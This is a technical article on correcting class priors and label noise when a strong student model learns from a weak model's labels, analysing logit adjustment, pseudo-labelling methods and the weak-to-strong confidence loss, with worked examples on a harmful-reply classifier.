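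| Threshold on the weak model's scores | Student's output for a certainly harmless reply | Student's output for a certainly harmful reply | Student's threshold for best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 0.226 (matches the prior) | 0.077 | 0.303 | 0.190 |
| 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.490 | 0.328 |
| 0.100 | 0.349 | 0.736 | 0.542 |

The labels in the second row contain exactly the right number of positives, but a student that keeps its threshold at one half would classify every reply as harmless, because its output never exceeds 0.303. A wrong class balance does not always require a new threshold. The two-score model's raw labels make 26% of the pool positive instead of 10%, but both flip rates are 20%, so the best threshold for the student is still one half.

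Balanced accuracy is easier to optimise because doing so doesn't require knowing the flip rates. In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved that the classifier with the best balanced accuracy on the flipped labels also has the best balanced accuracy on the true ones. Setting the student's threshold to the share of positives among the hard labels gives this classifier. They also present evidence that balanced accuracy and AUC, the area under the ROC curve, are essentially the only measures with this property.

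For AUC, let $\alpha$ be the share of positive labels that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of negative labels that are wrong. Then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{hard labels}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{true labels}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

If the labels match the prior on the Beta(1,9) pool, a student with a true AUC of 0.90 scores only 0.59 against the hard labels. A better student still scores higher than a worse one, so the hard labels are useful for choosing between students even though the measured AUCs are far too low.

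### Building the flip rates into the loss

Natarajan and colleagues also give two ways to correct the student's loss so that its threshold can stay at one half. One is to weight errors on examples labelled positive by $1-\alpha^*$ and errors on examples labelled negative by $\alpha^*$, where $\alpha^*$ is the threshold above. For the labels that match the prior, an error on a positive label then counts 4.3 times as much as an error on a negative one.

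Their other correction replaces the loss with one that equals the true loss on average. Write $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ for the loss the student would incur if the example were harmful or harmless. The corrected losses are

$$\text{positive label: } \frac{(1-r_-)\ell_+ - r_+\ell_-}{1-r_+-r_-}, \qquad \text{negative label: } \frac{(1-r_+)\ell_- - r_-\ell_+}{1-r_+-r_-}.$$

With the same labels, the corrected losses are $4.09\,\ell_+ - 3.09\,\ell_-$ for a positive label and $1.34\,\ell_- - 0.34\,\ell_+$ for a negative one. A true positive gets a positive label 30% of the time and a negative label 70% of the time, so its average corrected loss is exactly $\ell_+$. The large coefficients of opposite sign make training noisier, and they grow as the denominator shrinks. At a threshold of one half on the weak model's scores, the denominator is about 0.01.

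*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most corrections of this kind require the flip rates, and that estimating them usually takes clean labels or further assumptions. A gold set can provide estimates, but they may be imprecise. With 20 gold positives, the 95% interval for a recall of 30% ran from 15% to 52%, so the student's best threshold could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.30. It is simpler to run the sweep described earlier on the student's own scores, with gold labels that were not used to choose the first threshold.

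Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues also show how to estimate the flip rates without clean labels. If some replies are certainly harmless and others certainly harmful, the student's lowest output is $r_-$ and its highest is $1-r_+$. This estimate works only if the flips are random.

### Errors that follow the weak model's scores

Hardening mislabels every harmful reply that scores below the threshold and none that score above it, so the flip rate within a class is either 0 or 1, depending on the score. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) describes a single flip rate for each class as a very special case of label noise, and hardened labels don't fit that case.

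How much this matters depends on what the student can see. Let $z$ stand for the features of a reply that the student uses. It learns the probability of a positive label given those features,

$$P(p > t \mid z).$$

If $z$ contains no information about the weak model's score beyond what the true class reveals, this reduces to the random-flip formula, with $\eta$ now the probability of harm given $z$. If the student can reconstruct the weak model's score from $z$, it can learn the threshold and output only 0 or 1. The original ranking can't be recovered from those outputs. On the Beta(1,9) pool, the weak model has an AUC of 0.76. A student that copies its hard labels perfectly has an AUC of 0.61 if the share of positive labels matches the prior, and 0.505 if the threshold was one half.

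The range of the copying student's outputs also can't be used to estimate flip rates, because the outputs run from 0 to 1, which would imply that no label is wrong.

Real students probably fall between these extremes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the middle ground exactly for a simplified case, in which the student fits its labels by squared error on a fixed set of features. Split the weak labels' error $e$ into a part $e_\parallel$ that the student's features can represent and a part $e_\perp$ that they cannot. Then

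$$\text{weak model's risk} = \lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2 + \lVert e_\perp\rVert^2, \qquad \text{student's risk} = A + \lVert e_\parallel\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the student's risk if trained on true labels. The student filters out $e_\perp$ and inherits $e_\parallel$ in full. In one of their examples, two sets of weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's risk is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

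The formula implies that almost any student will inherit an error in the overall share of positives, because a bias term is enough to represent a constant. The student's average prediction on the pool will match the average label, whether that is 10% or 0.2%. It may filter out some errors on particular replies.

Determining how the error divides requires true labels as well as unlabelled data. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical unlabelled observations, where training on the same supervisor's labels lowers the squared error by 3 in one and raises it by 1 in the other. Correcting the loss for flips that vary between examples is even more demanding. The standard correction then needs the flip rates for every example (*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, 2021), and a few hundred gold labels are not enough to estimate them.

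### What AUC misses

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an error in the prior may not affect it. On the Beta(1,9) pool, correcting the prior raised accuracy from 66% to 90% but left the AUC at 0.76.

*Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which concerns telescope data, observes that when labels are flipped at random, the ideal classifiers for the noisy and the clean labels have exactly the same ROC curve, so only the threshold remains to be chosen. A weak-to-strong experiment that reports only AUC, as EleutherAI's did, would therefore not reveal whether the student ever predicts the positive class.

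Accuracy shows such a failure on balanced test data but not on the chatbot pool. AUC shows the loss of ranking when the student copies the cut, which accuracy on the pool can miss. Another simple check, comparing the student's average prediction with the share of positives in the gold set, reveals an error in the prior without requiring a threshold.

### Class weights, logit adjustment and the student's threshold

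Instead of correcting the labels before training, one can leave them imbalanced and correct the loss, or change the student's threshold after training.

Class weights multiply the loss on each example by a number that depends on its label. If positive labels get $w$ times the weight of negative ones, a flexible student with unlimited data learns odds that are $w$ times too high. Thresholding its output at 0.5 is then equivalent to thresholding an unweighted student's output at $1/(1+w)$. With 10% positive labels and a weight of nine, the equivalent threshold is 0.1.

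Logit adjustment works on the logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities. In Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, it takes two forms. After ordinary training, one can subtract a multiple of the log class share from each logit $f_y(x)$ and choose the class with the largest result:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; f_y(x) - \tau\log\pi_y.$$

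Alternatively, one can add the same terms inside the loss during training,

$$\ell(y, f(x)) = -\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_{k}e^{f_k(x)+\tau\log\pi_k}},$$

and then predict from $f$ as usual. At $\tau=1$, both aim for the best balanced accuracy. For a student trained on hard labels, $\pi_y$ has to be the share of each class among those labels, because that is the balance it learned. With two classes, the adjustment after training amounts to setting the student's threshold to the hardened share. The 2015 result on flipped labels shows that this remains right for balanced accuracy even when many labels are wrong, provided the flips are random.

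Correcting the class prior is not enough to maximize the student's accuracy. On the Beta(1,9) pool, the labels that match the prior already have the right class shares, so the correction changes nothing. But the student's best threshold is 0.19, because wrong labels compress the range of its outputs, and correcting the prior does not undo that compression.

In the ideal case, with unlimited data and a flexible student, class weights, logit adjustment and a moved threshold all produce the same classifier. If the labelling errors are random, so does any threshold on the weak model's scores, as long as the student's threshold compensates for it. With neural networks and limited data, differences appear. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues trained image classifiers on datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones, known as long-tailed data. The table gives the error averaged over classes,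 in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 38.7 |
| Adjusted after training, $\tau=1$ | 22.6 | 58.2 | 49.7 | 34.0 |
| Adjusted after training, best $\tau$ | 19.1 | 57.9 | 49.6 | 33.8 |
| Adjusted in the loss, $\tau=1$ | 22.3 | 56.1 | 48.9 | 33.6 |

Correcting in the loss worked slightly better than correcting after training at equal strength. On CIFAR-10, tuning the strength of the correction applied after training helped more. These experiments used only true labels, so they measure how well the corrections handle rare classes but not a weak model's mistakes.

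### Where the corrections part ways

Class weights lose their effect when a network can fit every training label, because weighting a near-zero loss by nine changes little. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues cite earlier work on this, and recommend the adjusted loss partly because it requires a larger margin for rare classes. Hardened labels may be especially prone to this problem. Thresholding the weak model's scores separates the labelled classes perfectly, so a student that can reproduce those scores can fit all the labels. Soft labels such as 0.3 or 0.6 don't divide the examples into classes that could be separated this way.

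A class with almost no labels is harder to correct. Thresholding the Beta(1,9) scores at one half leaves 195 positive labels, and 88 of them are wrong. Balancing the loss would give every positive label, including the wrong ones, 512 times the weight of a negative label. Moving the student's threshold would not improve the ranking it learned from those 195 examples. In the two-score pool after prior correction, a threshold of one half leaves no positive labels, so the class weight is infinite, $\log\pi_y$ is undefined and the training data doesn't distinguish harmful replies from others. The only fix here is to change the labels, by lowering the labeling threshold or keeping the scores as soft labels.

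The rare class may also look different in new data. Logit adjustment assumes that only the class frequencies change (label shift), but *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) warns that a few training examples may not represent a rare class well enough for this assumption to hold in practice.

Correcting twice is another risk. A model trained with the adjusted loss already estimates balanced probabilities, and Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues expect a further adjustment after training to do harm. With 10% positive labels, each correction multiplies the odds by nine, so applying both is like cutting the original probabilities at 0.012. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested a similar combination on a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class is 100 times the size of its smallest. Resampling here means drawing training examples from every class equally often:

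| Correction | All classes | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rare classes by five points but lowered it on the common ones by nearly 14. Someone who cares mainly about the rare classes might accept that, but the combination no longer corrects to equal proportions.

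Instead of the label frequencies, *Prior2Posterior* (2024) uses the model's own average prediction as the old prior, the same choice that helped EM when scores were biased. Applied to classifiers trained with existing methods for imbalanced data, this raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 0.4 to 1.7 on iNaturalist. If the label frequencies are unknown, one can learn the shift in logits from a balanced validation set, as *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) describes.

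### Recent work on the strength of the correction

Papers disagree about whether $\tau$ should be 1, mainly because they address different questions. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, prove that if $\tau$ is not 1, the adjusted loss does not lead to the best balanced accuracy, even with unlimited data. Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, tested several values of $\tau$ on long-tailed image data and found that 1 did not give the highest average recall on most of the datasets.

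Both can be true, because real training sets are finite. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks fit rare classes less well and also lose more accuracy on them when tested on new images. On ImageNet, recall on the rare classes fell by nearly half from training to test data. A formula based only on class frequencies does not account for this drop. Zhu and colleagues also note that a correction after training moves the decision boundary without changing the network's internal representation, so the correction's success depends on the quality of the logits.

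Cortes and colleagues return to weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency, but they also divide the logits by a separate constant for each class, by default proportional to the cube root of the number of examples in that class. Their error bound for this loss grows with $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest class, while the bound for logit-adjusted losses grows at least as fast as $1/p_{\min}$. With 10% positive labels, the two factors are about 3 and 10. With the 0.2% that a threshold of one half leaves in the Beta(1,9) pool, they are about 23 and 512. The difference was much smaller in the experiments, where the weighted loss did slightly better under severe imbalance and a generalised version of logit adjustment did slightly better on the common benchmarks.

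These results support tuning $\tau$ on gold labels, starting from 1, when a student is trained on a weak model's labels. With two classes and a correction made after training, tuning $\tau$ is another way of tuning the threshold.

### Distribution alignment

The problem recurs in semi-supervised methods because the model being trained also produces the labels for the next step. If it starts to underpredict a class, it produces fewer labels for that class and then underpredicts it further. From 2019 onwards, researchers developed several ways to adjust these pseudo-labels during training.

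Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *ReMixMatch*, introduced distribution alignment, based on an idea from 1992. The method keeps a running average $\tilde p(y)$ of the model's predictions over the last 128 batches of unlabelled data. It multiplies each new prediction $q$ by the ratio of the desired class shares $p(y)$ to that average, and rescales:

$$\tilde q = \text{Normalize}\!\left(q \times \frac{p(y)}{\tilde p(y)}\right).$$

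The desired shares come from the labelled examples, though a known prior could take their place.

In the two-score pool, the average prediction is 35.6%. Aligning to a target of 10% turns 0.8 into 0.45 and 0.2 into 0.05. The new average is 15%, because rescaling each prediction undoes part of the correction. Repeating the step brings the average to 10% and the scores to 0.308 and 0.027, the same as prior matching gives.

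Alignment controls the average prediction but not the share of hard labels each class receives. After one step, both scores are already below one half, so choosing the more probable class would label every reply harmless. ReMixMatch keeps soft labels but sharpens them after alignment by raising each probability to a power above 1 and rescaling. Squaring the fully aligned scores and rescaling would lower their average from 10% to about 4%, so sharpening also takes probability away from the rare class.

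The method reached 93.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labelled images, while its predecessor needed 4,000 to reach 93.58%. CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, and the gain also came partly from a new way of distorting the training images, so these results are weak evidence of how well alignment works on imbalanced data.

Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues (2021), in *AdaMatch*, extended the approach to unlabelled data that differ from the labelled data. AdaMatch takes its target from the model's average output on the labelled examples rather than from a count of their labels, since a poor model may be unable to match the true shares. It also replaces the fixed confidence threshold with a relative one,

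$$c = \tau \times \text{mean confidence on the labelled data},$$

where confidence is the probability of the most likely class and $\tau$, unrelated to the $\tau$ in logit adjustment, is 0.9. A model that is 80% confident on average thus needs a confidence of 72% for a pseudo-label.

The paper warns that alignment may do harm if the two datasets have different class proportions, though it reports that alignment helped significantly in practice. In the two-score example, if the labelled data are balanced, the target is 50%, and one alignment step turns 0.8 into 0.88 and 0.2 into 0.31. Only the high scores pass the 72% threshold, so all 26,000 pseudo-labels are positive, although 18,000 of those replies are harmless. With the correct target of 10%, only the low scores pass, and all 74,000 pseudo-labels are negative. In either case, a common threshold excludes one class from the pseudo-labels,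 so only the labelled data include both.

On DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles such as photographs and sketches, one gold label per class from the new domain raised AdaMatch's accuracy by 6.1 points, and five per class raised it by 13.6.

### Thresholds for each class

*FlexMatch* (2021) lowers the threshold for classes that the model has learned less well. If $\sigma(c)$ is the number of unlabelled examples that the model confidently assigns to class $c$, the basic rule is

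$$\tau_c = \tau\,\frac{\sigma(c)}{\max_k \sigma(k)}.$$

*FreeMatch* (2022) also ties the overall threshold to the model's average confidence, and scales it for each class by the model's average probability for that class. Neither method needs a class prior. But a class can have few confident predictions because it is difficult or rare, and the model's outputs don't distinguish the two.

With two classes, lowering these thresholds also has a limit, because both methods choose the most probable class before checking whether its probability meets the threshold. In the Beta(1,9) pool, only 195 replies are more likely harmful than not, so even a threshold of zero for the harmful class yields at most 195 positive labels. Getting more requires correcting the probabilities before choosing a class, or using a cutoff below one half, as in the earlier sections.

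Other methods were designed for imbalanced data. *DARP* (2020) changes the pseudo-labels as little as possible while making their class totals match given proportions for the pool. *CReST* (2021) trains in several rounds and adds pseudo-labelled examples to the training set after each, keeping more of those from rare classes, whose pseudo-labels tend to be few but accurate. With $L$ classes ordered from most to least common and $N_l$ labelled examples in class $l$, it keeps a fraction

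$$\mu_l = \left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{a}$$

of the examples predicted to belong to class $l$, with $a$ controlling the strength. If 10% of the labelled replies are harmful and $a=1$, it keeps all the positive pseudo-labels and one in nine of the negative ones. Applied to the 195 positive labels above, that still gives a set with only 1.7% positives. Guo and Li (2022), in *Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning with Adaptive Thresholding*, choose the thresholds so that each class keeps the same fraction of its pseudo-labels as the largest class does at a fixed threshold.

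These methods differ in what they need to know about the class proportions:

| Method | What it adjusts | Source of the class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| ReMixMatch | Soft labels | Labelled examples, or a known prior |
| AdaMatch | Soft labels and one common threshold | Model's average output on labelled examples, or a known prior for the pool |
| FlexMatch | Threshold for each class | None; it counts the model's confident predictions |
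| FreeMatch | Common threshold and one for each class | None; it averages the model's probabilities |
| DARP | Soft labels | A known or estimated prior for the pool |
| CReST | Which hard labels to keep | Labelled examples |
| Guo and Li | Threshold for each class | Labelled examples, to identify the largest class |

The class proportions can safely be taken from labelled examples only if those examples have the same class balance as the pool. This is true of a random gold set but not of a weak model's balanced training data.

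If a fixed weak model supplies all the labels, there is no feedback to control, so one can align its scores to a gold estimate once, before training. Repeated adjustment becomes useful when the student's own predictions enter its training targets.

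## The adaptive threshold in the weak-to-strong confidence loss

In the original experiments with the confidence loss, Burns and colleagues rounded the student's predictions at a threshold that always put half of each batch in the positive class. This is roughly right when the classes are balanced. On a pool with 10% positives, it would wrongly round 40% of the examples up to positive, even if the student ranked every positive above every negative.

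### How the loss works

Write $f_w(x)$ for the weak label of an example, $f(x)$ for the student's current prediction and $t$ for the threshold. The student's training target is

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x), \qquad \hat f_t(x) = I[f(x) > t],$$

and the loss is the cross-entropy, or log loss, between the student's prediction and this target. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much of the target comes from the student itself.

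Suppose the weak label for a reply is 0.3 and the student predicts 0.6. Training on the weak label alone would pull the prediction down towards 0.3. With $t = 0.5$, the student's prediction rounds to 1, so the target is 0.65 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.825 at $\alpha = 0.75$, and training pushes the prediction up. If the student had predicted 0.4, its prediction would round to 0, and the target would be 0.15 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.075 at $\alpha = 0.75$.

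The target lies between $\alpha$ and 1 if the student's prediction rounds to 1, and between 0 and $1-\alpha$ if it rounds to 0. These ranges no longer overlap once $\alpha$ reaches one half. If the threshold stayed at one half, the weak label could then never move the target to the other side of one half from the student's prediction. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a weak label below 0.375 would still move the target below one half when the prediction rounds to 1.

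Burns and colleagues used a maximum $\alpha$ of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others. They increased $\alpha$ linearly from zero to its maximum over the first 20% of training, which gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own predictions have much weight in the loss.

### What a moving threshold prevents

With a fixed threshold, a student that leans towards one class can get stuck predicting only that class. Take the two-score weak model on balanced data, where half of the weak labels are 0.8 and half are 0.2. Suppose all the student's predictions are below one half when $\alpha$ reaches 0.5. They all round to 0, so the targets are 0.4 and 0.1. A student that fits these targets exactly still has every prediction below one half, so it continues to classify every example as negative.

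A threshold at the batch median prevents this, because half of the predictions always round to 1. If the student ranks the examples in the same order as the weak model, its targets become 0.9 and 0.1.

When a class is rare, a fixed threshold of one half lowers the average target even if the student's scores are calibrated. In the Beta(1,9) pool, a student that has learned the weak model's calibrated scores puts only 0.2% of the replies above one half. Its average target therefore drops from 10% to about 5% at $\alpha = 0.5$, and to under 3% at $\alpha = 0.75$.

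The adaptive threshold in effect applies the class-prior matching rule to the student's scores. Unlike distribution alignment, it fixes the share of positive labels, and it assigns them to the examples the student scores highest.

Burns and colleagues point out that the adaptive threshold builds a prior over the labels into training, and that it is practical only when there are few classes. With 100 classes, a batch of 32 examples can't include most of them.

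### The released code

According to a footnote in the paper, one half stands for the class prior, and for unbalanced data the share should come from the weak model's predictions. The code that Burns and colleagues released does this by averaging the weak labels in each batch and setting the threshold so that the same share of the student's predictions rounds to 1. If the weak labels in a batch average 0.3, the top 30% of the student's predictions become positive.

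The code differs from the paper in other ways too:

| Setting | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each batch that rounds to 1 | Exactly half | The batch's mean weak label |
| Maximum $\alpha$ | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the others | 0.5 |
| Warm-up | Straight rise over the first 20% of training | Rise to 0.05 over the first 10%, then a jump to 0.5 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |

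The jump looks like a mistake, because the code multiplies the maximum by the fraction of training completed, which is only 0.1 when the warm-up ends. Dividing that fraction by the length of the warm-up would have given a smooth rise. According to the accompanying notes, the code is not well tested and does not use exactly the paper's settings, but it gives qualitatively similar results when the gap between the models is large and the user averages over several random seeds.

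The code's rule usefully keeps the average target equal to the average weak label for any value of $\alpha$, because the share of predictions that round to 1 equals the average weak label. The student's own predictions change which examples count as positive but barely change the total.

The match is inexact in small batches because the code effectively rounds the number of positives up when the weak labels are soft. At an average weak label of 0.10, a batch of 32 gets four positives instead of 3.2. The relative error grows as the class becomes rarer. At a prior of 1%, nearly every batch of 32 would get one positive, about three times the expected 0.32.

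### Forcing half of each batch to be positive

Even on balanced data, a random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 positives. The number varies by about 2.8 in either direction, and only 14% of batches have exactly 16. If a batch has 18 and the student ranks perfectly, the two lowest-ranked positives round to 0. The expected number of such errors, with $K$ for the number of positives, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|K-16| = 16\binom{32}{16}\Big/2^{32} \approx 2.2,$$

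or 7% of the batch. The figure is 10% for batches of 16 and 3.5% for batches of 128.

These errors probably do little damage, because they fall on the examples closest to the boundary, and an example on the wrong side in one batch may be on the right side the next time it appears. Using the mean weak label reduces the errors slightly, because a batch with more positives than usual tends to have higher weak labels. With the two-score model on balanced data, the expected number of errors falls from 2.2 to about 1.8.

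At a prior of 10%, a batch contains 3.2 positives on average, so forcing 16 rounded labels to be 1 mislabels an average of 12.8 harmless replies, which is 40% of the batch and 44% of its harmless replies. The errors no longer average out across batches, because a harmless reply that ranks just below the harmful ones will land in the top half of almost every batch.

Since $\alpha$ is at least one half after the warm-up, all of these replies have targets of at least 0.5. A student that fits these targets would call half the pool harmful. Its accuracy would be 60% despite its perfect ranking, compared with 90% for a rule that calls every reply harmless.

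Moving the student's threshold after training could recover some of this loss, but the loss function has also made the distinction harder to learn. If two replies in the top half of the batch have weak labels of 0.8 and 0.2, their targets at $\alpha = 0.75$ are 0.95 and 0.80, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 15.

### When the mean weak label is wrong

The footnote's remedy works if the weak labels are calibrated on the pool. On the Beta(1,9) pool, they average 10%, so 10% of the student's predictions round to 1, which is the right share.

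The two-score model was calibrated on balanced data, and its weak labels on the pool average 35.6%. EM gives the same estimate after its first update and reaches the true 10% with further updates, so the released code in effect stops after one update.

One could instead estimate the prior before training, either from a gold set or by running EM to convergence on calibrated scores, and use that estimate to set the share of positives. The table compares the options for the two-score pool. The errors assume a student that ranks perfectly, and the last two columns give the average target that the student trains on:

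| Source of the share that rounds to 1 | Positives per batch of 32 | Rounded the wrong way | Average target, $\alpha=0.5$ | Average target, $\alpha=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 16 | 12.8 (40%) | 43% | 46% |
| Mean weak label | 11.6 | 8.4 (26%) | 36% | 36% |
| Estimated prior of 10% | 3 | 1.3 (4%) | 22% | 16% |
| Estimated prior of 10%, with weak labels corrected to match | 3 | 1.3 (4%) | 10% | 10% |

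Changing only the threshold leaves the average target too high, because the weak labels are still part of the target. It is better to correct the weak labels first, which turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.308 and 0.027. The corrected labels then average 10%, and the released code can run unchanged. This recommendation is inferred from the arithmetic, and none of the experiments with the loss described here tested it.

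A rough estimate of the prior is good enough. Counting the positives in 200 gold labels gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, which is less than one example per batch. Running EM on overconfident scores is riskier. With scores of 0.95 and 0.05, EM estimated the prior at 23%, which would add about four false positives to each batch.

Small batches remain a problem for rare classes even when the estimate is exactly right. The error rate is only 4%, but the errors are concentrated among very few positives. With three forced positives per batch, about a fifth of them are wrong on average, and the threshold misses about a quarter of the harmful replies. Setting the threshold from more predictions, such as the student's last 1,000, would reduce this error if the student changes slowly enough for the older predictions to remain relevant.

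Perfect ranking is also an optimistic assumption. If the student ranked replies only as well as the weak model does on the Beta(1,9) pool, the threshold would still label the right share of replies positive, the top tenth, but 70% of them would be harmless, and a high $\alpha$ would reinforce those mistakes. Measuring the precision of the student's highest-ranked predictions on a gold set near the end of the warm-up can reveal this before $\alpha$ rises.

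### What the original experiments found

With the smallest weak model and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning.

Burns and colleagues found that students trained with the confidence loss agreed less often with the weak model, mainly because they copied fewer of its mistakes. The loss also reduced overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, using true labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 percentage points to the PGR under plain finetuning, but only about 5 under the confidence loss.

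Most of the confidence loss's benefit disappeared when the strong model could easily copy the weak model's labels. In one test, every prompt included an added sentence stating the weak model's prediction. Average PGR was then about 0.002 with plain finetuning and 0.05 with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. The 0.05 figure is very uncertain, with a reported margin of 0.11.

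These results are all for the complete loss. Burns and colleagues report that the balancing mechanism had a small or neutral effect for most datasets and pairs of models, but made a significant difference in a few settings. One would expect this pattern on balanced data, because a median threshold gives almost no benefit when the student's predictions are already centred on one half, but could help a lot when they have drifted to one side.

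The only evidence on unbalanced data is the brief report of negative results mentioned earlier. Burns and colleagues also saw negative results without the rebalancing procedure, by which they appear to mean the adaptive threshold. They give no numbers, and the passage concerns two simpler losses, so the results may not apply to the main loss.

A plausible reason the simpler losses fail is that a penalty that pushes predictions away from one half has a fixed threshold of one half. On the Beta(1,9) pool, it would push 99.8% of a calibrated student's predictions towards zero.

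### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI tested the loss with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak model and Llama 3 8B as the student, at $\alpha = 0.5$. The student processed one example at a time, and a single example has no useful median, so they set the threshold to the median of the latest 32 predictions. This median has about the same sampling error as one from a batch of 32 and, like the paper's rule, assumes balanced classes.

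The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets that remained after excluding four on which every model was nearly perfect. EleutherAI ran two one-sided significance tests, and neither was convincing. A paired t-test, based on the average gain, gave $p = 0.135$, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, based on the ranks of the differences, gave $p = 0.079$.

A test that only counted wins would have given $p = 0.013$ for 16 wins on 21 datasets. The tests that also considered the size of each difference were less favourable, so the drops on the other five datasets must have been fairly large compared with the typical gain. The confidence loss may help a little on most tasks and hurt noticeably on a few.

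A weak result is also unsurprising at this scale. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the original paper's graph of results and found little benefit from the confidence loss in that region. The paper's large gains came from much bigger gaps between the models. The replication therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the original result.

Because EleutherAI measured performance by AUC, which depends only on ranking, the experiment cannot show whether half was the right share of positives.

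EleutherAI also tried replacing the student's rounded predictions with its unrounded ones, which turns the extra term into a penalty on uncertainty. Another variant trained the student only on examples it was unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

### Later uses of the loss

In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the confidence loss to train GPT-2 models to pick the more harmless of two replies in a dataset of human-AI conversations. Because their batches held only 16 examples, they lowered $\alpha$ to 0.2 to limit the randomness that the loss introduces within a batch. The loss improved accuracy slightly.

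The class prior in their data may also be a problem. As the paper describes it, the preferred reply always comes first in each pair, so the correct answer is always 1. The paper does not specify how the threshold was set. If it was the batch median, half of the pairs would have rounded to the wrong answer, adding another source of instability. A fixed threshold of one half would avoid this problem.

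The main proposal of Yao and colleagues is to train the student with reverse KL divergence instead of the usual forward version. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and reversing it swaps the roles of the weak label and the student's prediction. They also tested the same swap in the cross-entropy, whose plain and reverse forms are

$$-f_w\log f - (1-f_w)\log(1-f) \quad\text{and}\quad -f\log f_w - (1-f)\log(1-f_w).$$

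The reverse version gave the more accurate student in every comparison that included the confidence term. But it would be a poor choice for a pool with a rare class. The reverse loss is linear in $f$, so it is lowest at $f = 1$ if the weak label is above one half and at $f = 0$ if it is below. A student flexible enough to fit every example would therefore learn the weak labels hardened at one half. On the Beta(1,9) pool, it would predict 195 positives instead of 10,000.

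Reverse KL divergence does not have this hidden threshold because it adds a term that rewards uncertainty in the student, which puts the minimum for each example at $f = f_w$.

The product loss, an alternative that Burns and colleagues tried, has a similar problem. Its target is proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities:

$$\frac{f\,f_w}{f\,f_w + (1-f)(1-f_w)}.$$

It needs no threshold and does not depend on the other examples in the batch, which might make it easier to adapt to text generation. In preliminary tests on two language tasks, it consistently beat plain finetuning but did worse than the main confidence loss.

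On unbalanced data, the product counts the class prior twice. Suppose the weak labels in the two-score pool have been corrected, and the student's initial prediction matches a weak label of 0.308. The target is then 0.165. Once the student reaches 0.165, the target drops to 0.081, and it keeps falling towards zero. The same happens for every weak label below one half, so the product loss would eventually remove all the positives from this pool.

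Other papers mostly treat the confidence loss as a baseline. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares its method with the confidence loss, the product loss and several losses based on other measures of distance between predictions. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) tries maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.75 on the student's own predictions, with the warm-up lasting 20%, 50% or all of the training data. If the weight rises linearly during warm-up, its average over the whole run is 90%, 75% or 50% of the maximum, respectively.

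All the datasets in the Bregman paper are class-balanced. Apart from the original paper's brief remark about negative results, none of the experiments described here shows how the confidence loss performs when one class is rare.
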